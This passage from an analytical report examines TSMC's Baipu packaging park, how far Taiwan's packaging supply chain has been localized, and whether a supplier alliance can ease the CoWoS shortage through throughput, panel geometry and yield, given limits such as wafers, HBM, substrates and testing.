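The project belongs to TSMC, the economics ministry and the Kaohsiung city government. The alliance is less directly involved. Jun He presented the project at the alliance's summit, and SEMI held an event about the park on the same day (孫, 2026, *布局半導體先進封裝設備供應鏈 白埔打造南部S廊帶關鍵基地*). Evertiq describes the park as a testing center for equipment and materials used in TSMC's packaging. A machine that passes there may still have to qualify separately at ASE, although it could skip some repeated tests if ASE accepts an ITRI certificate.

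#### Who pays and when it opens

The partners have not published how they will split the costs. A deputy economics minister told the SEMI event that the central government would build up local testing capacity for advanced packaging through ITRI and a public research center for the metal industry. Public money will therefore probably cover part of the shared testing, and TSMC will probably pay for its own buildings, but neither the government nor TSMC has given an amount.

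The park has no announced opening date either. The economics ministry approved it on 17 March 2026, and President Lai Ching-te attended the groundbreaking on 21 September. According to *「大南方新矽谷」的關鍵拼圖！總統出席白埔產業園區動土典禮* (謝, 2026), Lai said the site would shorten the path from new technology to mass production and help Taiwanese companies become suppliers for advanced processes.

The park covers about 89 hectares, and the city has set aside about 25 of them for suppliers. 廖 (2026) reported in *證實台積電進駐白埔園區設2座中心 經部：高市府9月中旬辦招商* that the ministry wants to attract large foreign companies to the northern part. City officials also hope that Kaohsiung's makers of metal parts, fasteners and precision machinery will move into chip equipment.

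### How far localization has come

The clearest measure of localization would be the share of packaging equipment and materials that TSMC and ASE buy in Taiwan, calculated the same way each year. Neither Jun He's reported speeches of 2025 and 2026 nor the economics ministry's statement on Baipu gave this share. DIGITIMES's *台積電扶植本土供應鏈成「第二艦隊」 共同開發取代採購模式* (2026) described how TSMC was bringing in Taiwanese suppliers through joint development and validation. This is evidence of a policy, but it does not show how much of TSMC's spending has moved to Taiwanese suppliers.

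Clear cases of a Taiwanese machine replacing an import are also hard to find. In a June 2026 headline, 三立新聞網 reported that the Taiwanese toolmaker GMM had made a breakthrough in panel packaging and that the economics ministry had confirmed it. The ministry had in fact approved a research and development project. GMM may well produce a competitive machine, but the approval does not show that a factory has chosen one over a foreign model.

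Even a reliable purchasing figure would be hard to interpret. A machine that a foreign company assembles in Taiwan could count as local or foreign, depending on the definition. Spending could also shift toward Taiwanese suppliers because they charge less, without changing how long a ramp takes. To test Jun He's argument directly, TSMC would have to compare how long nearby and distant suppliers take to correct similar faults.

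### Foreign parts

A machine from a Taiwanese company may still depend on imported pumps, motors, lasers or sensors. If one of these parts runs short, the supplier cannot deliver the machine, even if its workshop is near the factory. The share of equipment bought in Taiwan could therefore rise while dependence on foreign technology stays much the same.

Reliance on imported parts is a limited problem for the ramp. Many of the changes a new chip design requires are to software, settings, trays and nozzles, and a local team can make them without a new imported part. The supplier can also keep spare parts in stock. Some components, such as Delta's controls and Advantech's computers, already come from Taiwanese companies.

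The objection matters more when the aim is a secure supply. SEMIVISION says localization protects against geopolitical risk and reliance on single foreign suppliers of materials. But if a local assembler can buy its laser from only one foreign company, that reliance has moved one step up the supply chain. To remove the reliance, the assembler would need a second source for the laser or a design that works without it.

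### Earthquakes and military risk

Suppliers that gather around TSMC's factories also face the same risks as the factories. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. In June 2026, TSMC had advanced packaging plants in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung and Tainan, and was building another in Chiayi, according to 中央社's *台積電先進封裝廠5地開花 傳評估中科二林設廠未獲證實* (2026). All six places, like Kaohsiung, are in western Taiwan.

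An earthquake would probably damage some of these sites more than others. If it stopped a plant in Tainan, engineers from Hsinchu could get there the same day to realign its machines, sooner than a team from abroad. Local suppliers would be a weakness mainly if the same earthquake damaged both the factory and the only workshop that made its spare parts.

Localizing supply protects Taiwan's factories much better against trouble in a supplier's home country than against a blockade of Taiwan or a war there. Local stocks and engineers might keep a line running for a while, but TSMC would still need to import materials and HBM and ship the finished packages out.

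Suppliers can reduce this risk by keeping a second plant or team abroad. A multinational such as Fujifilm can do so more easily than a small Taiwanese toolmaker, which may not be able to afford another site. The TSS alliance lets smaller companies share the cost of serving customers in the United States, but any engineers they send there are no longer close to the packaging lines in Taiwan.

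## How far the alliance can relieve the CoWoS shortage

CoWoS was still scarce in late 2026, and TSMC had given no date for the shortage to end. On TSMC's 15 October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

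That remark was about wafers in general. Wei had addressed packaging in July, when he said that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS was still in short supply in September, as were the two newest wafer processes, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

### What TSMC and ASE have said

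TSMC plans to build 13 factories in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). The 13 include both leading-edge wafer factories and packaging factories, but TSMC did not say how many of each it will build. Its prepared remarks in October also included no monthly figure for CoWoS.

TSMC plans to invest US$60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that 10 to 20 percent would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask making "and others". That comes to between $6 billion and $12.8 billion, but the share for CoWoS is unknown.

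ASE has little spare capacity. Its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told shareholders in June that AI demand had almost immediately used up all the capacity the company had prepared over several years (DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026)). CoWoS contract work has become the main source of growth at SPIL, an ASE subsidiary, according to 李's *日月光投控成長加速中 旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後共同貴人* (2026). SPIL's profit in the first half of 2026 was NT$20.8 billion, more than in all of 2025. Prices were also rising, so the higher profit is weak evidence of higher volume.

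### What analysts and news reports estimate

The most specific capacity figures come from 虎嗅网, which put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 12,000 wafers a month in 2023 and 80,000 in 2025, with a target of about 120,000 for 2026. The article gives no source for them, and the more than sixfold increase from 2023 to 2025 is hard to reconcile with the Taipei Times report from the alliance's launch, which said that capacity had "more than doubled" in two years. The two reports may cover different months, but the 虎嗅网 figures are best read as rough estimates.

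Several reports describe work moving to other companies. 中央社's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026) named Intel and four Taiwanese companies, ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC. 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026) reported that by late October the largest packaging companies were so full that orders were reaching smaller ones such as OSE and Greatek. It also reported a rumor that TSMC would raise CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent. A broker cited in 三立新聞網's *封測產能吃緊全面暴漲！「這大廠」Q4毛利率有望衝23% 目標價上看843元* (2026) thought the shortage was spreading to the packaging of older and analog chips. None of these reports gives the number of CoWoS wafers passed to OSATs.

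Some of the relief comes from TSMC's competitor Intel. Its EMIB packaging joins chips through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. Wei said TSMC would welcome more suppliers of packaging that meets customers' needs, and suggested that tight packaging capacity had already limited customers' growth somewhat (Liu, 2026, in *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*).

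Yole expects most of the factory expansion projects at TSMC, ASE, Amkor and others to finish in 2027 and 2028, according to 虎嗅网. The shortage could last beyond then if demand keeps growing.

### The three terms of output

A simple formula shows where the alliance could help:

**good packages = wafers processed × packages per wafer × yield**

The wafers here are the ones that carry the interposers. The processor chips come from other wafers, and a shortage of those wafers can leave a packaging line idle.

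#### Wafers processed

The alliance's packaging process group could help factories process more wafers by making machines more productive and by preventing unannounced changes that force factories to test machines again. The standards group could help new machines start working sooner by shortening the work of connecting them to a factory's software.

Faster qualification, however, mostly brings output forward. Suppose a new line can process 10,000 wafers a month, with 12 packages per wafer and a yield of 90 percent. If it reaches full output a month early, the factory gets a one-time gain of up to 108,000 good packages. After that, the line produces no more than it would have anyway.

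Machine deliveries seem to have become a bigger problem during 2026. In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it planned well ahead with toolmakers. In October, Huang again described this planning but acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. The remark covered all of TSMC's equipment, including machines for wafer production. 三立新聞網 reported that longer waits for machines were delaying CoWoS deliveries.

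Common specifications could save toolmakers some engineering time, since they would not have to build a different tray system for each customer, but would not give them more workshop space or lasers. SEMI (2026) expected worldwide sales of packaging and assembly equipment to grow 9.2 percent in 2026, after rising 19.6 percent to a record $6 billion in 2025. The category excludes some of the machines used for CoWoS, so the slower growth does not by itself show that toolmakers have reached full capacity.

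#### Packages per wafer

AI packages are getting larger, so fewer of them fit on a wafer. Engineers measure them in multiples of the 26-by-33-millimeter printing limit. Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages 5 times that size and developing versions 9 and 14 times that size.

Rectangles also fit badly on a round wafer. The table shows how many square interposers fit on each of three carriers, ignoring the saw cuts and the unusable edge. Both panel sizes are examples.

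| Carrier | 5 times the printing limit (65.5 mm wide) | Area used | 14 times the limit (109.6 mm wide) | Area used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round wafer, 300 mm across | 12 | 73% | 3 | 51% |
| Square panel, 300 mm wide | 16 | 76% | 4 | 53% |
| Square panel, 600 mm wide | 81 | 97% | 25 | 83% |

A wafer that carries 12 of the smaller interposers carries only three of the larger ones. Each larger interposer holds 2.8 times as much chip area, but the total chip area per wafer falls by 30 percent. The computing power TSMC supplies could therefore grow more slowly than the number of wafers it processes each year.

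How much waste a square panel avoids depends on its size. The 300-millimeter panel wastes almost as much of its area as the wafer, because its width is not close to a multiple of the package's. The 600-millimeter panel wastes much less, and for the larger packages it holds 64 percent more of them per unit of area than a wafer. 三立新聞網 reported from the alliance's 2026 summit that software-driven processing of square wafers could greatly raise utilization, but it gave no percentage.

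Panels are harder to process evenly than wafers. Even at a yield of 60 percent, the large panel in this example would produce more good packages per unit of area than a wafer line with a yield of 90 percent. But no factory would accept a 60 percent yield, because four packages in ten would fail and the expensive processors and HBM in them would be lost. Panel lines therefore need yields close to those of wafer lines to be of much use.

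SEMI scheduled a free seminar in Kaohsiung for 18 November 2026 on moving from wafer-level to panel-level manufacturing. The economics ministry's industrial development agency was the organizer, with the alliance and a public research center for the metal industry as co-organizers. SEMI's advance program lists speakers from TSMC, ASE, the substrate maker Kinsus, the materials company AEMC, and the panel equipment makers Manz Taiwan and Group Up. The topics include warping, uniform processing over large areas, machine precision and defect analysis.

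Each company could send at most two people, and SEMI reviewed the applications. Toolmakers can learn from a seminar of this kind which problems TSMC and ASE consider urgent, but they still need trials on a working line. Volume production of CoPoS, TSMC's panel version of CoWoS, is probably still about three years away, so panels will not relieve the CoWoS shortage of 2026. Powertech is closer to mass production with another panel technology, fan-out panel-level packaging, although 三立新聞網 reported that investors were still watching its yield.

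#### Yield

If packaging takes ten assembly steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of packages survive. At 98 percent per step, about 82 percent survive (0.98¹⁰). Raising the success rate of each step from 98 to 99 percent therefore yields about 11 percent more good packages from the same wafers.

At 100,000 wafers a month and 12 packages per wafer, the improvement would add about 105,000 packages a month without a new building or extra wafers.

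In the example, a 98 percent success rate per step would fall short of Jun He's 90 percent threshold, and 99 percent would only just meet it. With twenty steps, each would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time. Larger packages hold more chips and so tend to need more steps, which makes the threshold harder to reach with each generation.

The alliance works on yield mainly through its metrology and inspection group. Inspection can stop a factory from placing good chips on a faulty interposer and help engineers find the machine that causes the fault. Better-matched scanners would also reject fewer good packages. Better inspection may lower the reported yield at first, because the factory finds faults it used to miss.

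Eliminating every fault on a line with a 90 percent yield would raise its output by only about 11 percent. Wei described the yield of TSMC's current large packages as very good, so the remaining gain on them is probably smaller. The alliance could make a bigger difference on new packages and at companies with less CoWoS experience.

Higher yield also saves scarce chips, whereas an extra packaging line would need more of them. Suppose each package contains two processor chips and eight HBM stacks, all of which are lost if it fails. To get 100 good packages, a factory has to start about 122 at a yield of 98 percent per step but only 111 at 99 percent, which saves about 24 processor chips and 95 HBM stacks.

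### Limits outside the alliance's control

#### Leading-edge wafers

This limit clearly applies in late 2026. TSMC's management said on the January 2026 earnings call that the company's wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to a summary in *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, from the Taiwanese investment site statementdog. Wei said in July that the gap in leading-edge capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

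This seems to contradict Yole's view that packaging has replaced wafers as the usual limit, but both can be scarce at once. Which one limits a particular product depends on the customer's allocation of each. Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging resources, while Amazon's chip unit had recently received more 3-nanometer capacity. Extra packaging capacity would help a customer that has enough wafers but no CoWoS slot, but not one that is short only of wafers.

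New wafer factories take years to build, and TSMC's plans for them don't depend on the alliance. TSMC expects one new 3-nanometer factory in Tainan to start production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, and a Japanese one should start in 2028.

#### HBM

TSMC used 10 million HBM chips each quarter in 2025. If those were complete stacks, making 10 percent more packages of the same design would have required another million stacks a quarter. The alliance has no say in how many stacks the memory makers produce.

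The evidence that HBM is holding back production in late 2026 is weaker than the evidence that wafers are. On the October call, the analyst Laura Chen asked about possible constraints on AI chips, naming HBM along with substrate film, packaging and electric power. The question shows that investors were worried about HBM, but not how many packages were delayed by a lack of memory.

#### Substrates and glass cloth

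A substrate contains layers of insulating film and a core stiffened with glass cloth. 虎嗅网 reported that Yole sees supply concentrating around a few companies, including Ajinomoto for the film and Nittobo for T-glass, a cloth that expands very little when heated. Both companies are Japanese, and neither appears on the published list of the alliance's launch members.

The substrate maker Unimicron belongs to the alliance. Unimicron and its Japanese competitor Ibiden are both expanding, but most of the projects Yole lists will finish in 2027 and 2028. Substrates and glass cloth are therefore likely to remain in short supply in late 2026, although Yole's assessment, at least as 虎嗅网 reports it, does not include an estimate of how much the shortages reduce CoWoS output.

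The alliance could help engineers qualify a second film or cloth, but a new supplier would still have to build a plant. A substitute that warps more when heated could also lower the factory's yield enough to outweigh the extra supply.

#### Testing

Yole expects testing to remain a bottleneck until 2028 or 2029, about a year longer than packaging. Testing checks whether the chips work, while inspection looks for physical faults between assembly steps. Manufacturers cannot ship untested packages to customers, so more CoWoS output may at first only lengthen the queue for testing. Two alliance members, Chroma and WinWay, sell test equipment, but none of the three working groups is responsible for adding test capacity.

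#### Factory space and investment

Delivering a machine early does not increase output until a cleanroom is ready for it. TSMC's building program suggests that it needs more space, but the company has not said whether buildings or machines currently limit CoWoS output more. The planned test site at Baipu would not add production space, since its small line is for validating equipment.

TSMC decides how much capacity to build and tries to avoid overbuilding. Wei said in October that the company had sent its own teams to check the progress and power supply of data centers in the United States, and that the results were good. TSMC expects to invest significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

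A faster ramp could lead TSMC to order later. If a line reaches full output in three quarters instead of a little over four, the company can wait about a quarter longer to see whether demand is real before committing money. That would reduce the risk of idle factories, but customers would not necessarily get more packages.

### Can the alliance take credit for any of the growth?

TSMC had already more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in the two years before the alliance launched, and it was planning new capacity directly with toolmakers. The alliance's working groups were still described as planned in August 2026, so most of the machines that raised output that year must have been ordered before the groups could have agreed on anything.

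The growth figures do not show a jump after the launch either. If 虎嗅网 is right, TSMC raised its monthly capacity by an average of 34,000 wafers a year between 2023 and 2025, and aimed to raise it by about 40,000 in 2026. The difference is small for such rough numbers, and higher investment could easily explain it. In percentage terms, the 2026 target implies slower growth than in the previous years.

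In its July 2026 release, SEMI credits the alliance with strengthening collaboration and Taiwan's role in the supply chain, but does not mention any increase in packaging output. Informal contact may have helped some suppliers, for example by putting a toolmaker in touch with the right engineer at ASE. Nobody has published a case where such contact led to faster delivery or higher yield.

To show that it contributed to future capacity growth, the alliance would need measurements from before and after a specific change. TSMC and ASE could compare how long similar machines take to qualify with and without a common interface, or how many good packages two scanners reject before and after engineers match the scanners with a golden sample. These comparisons would work even if total capacity were growing for other reasons.
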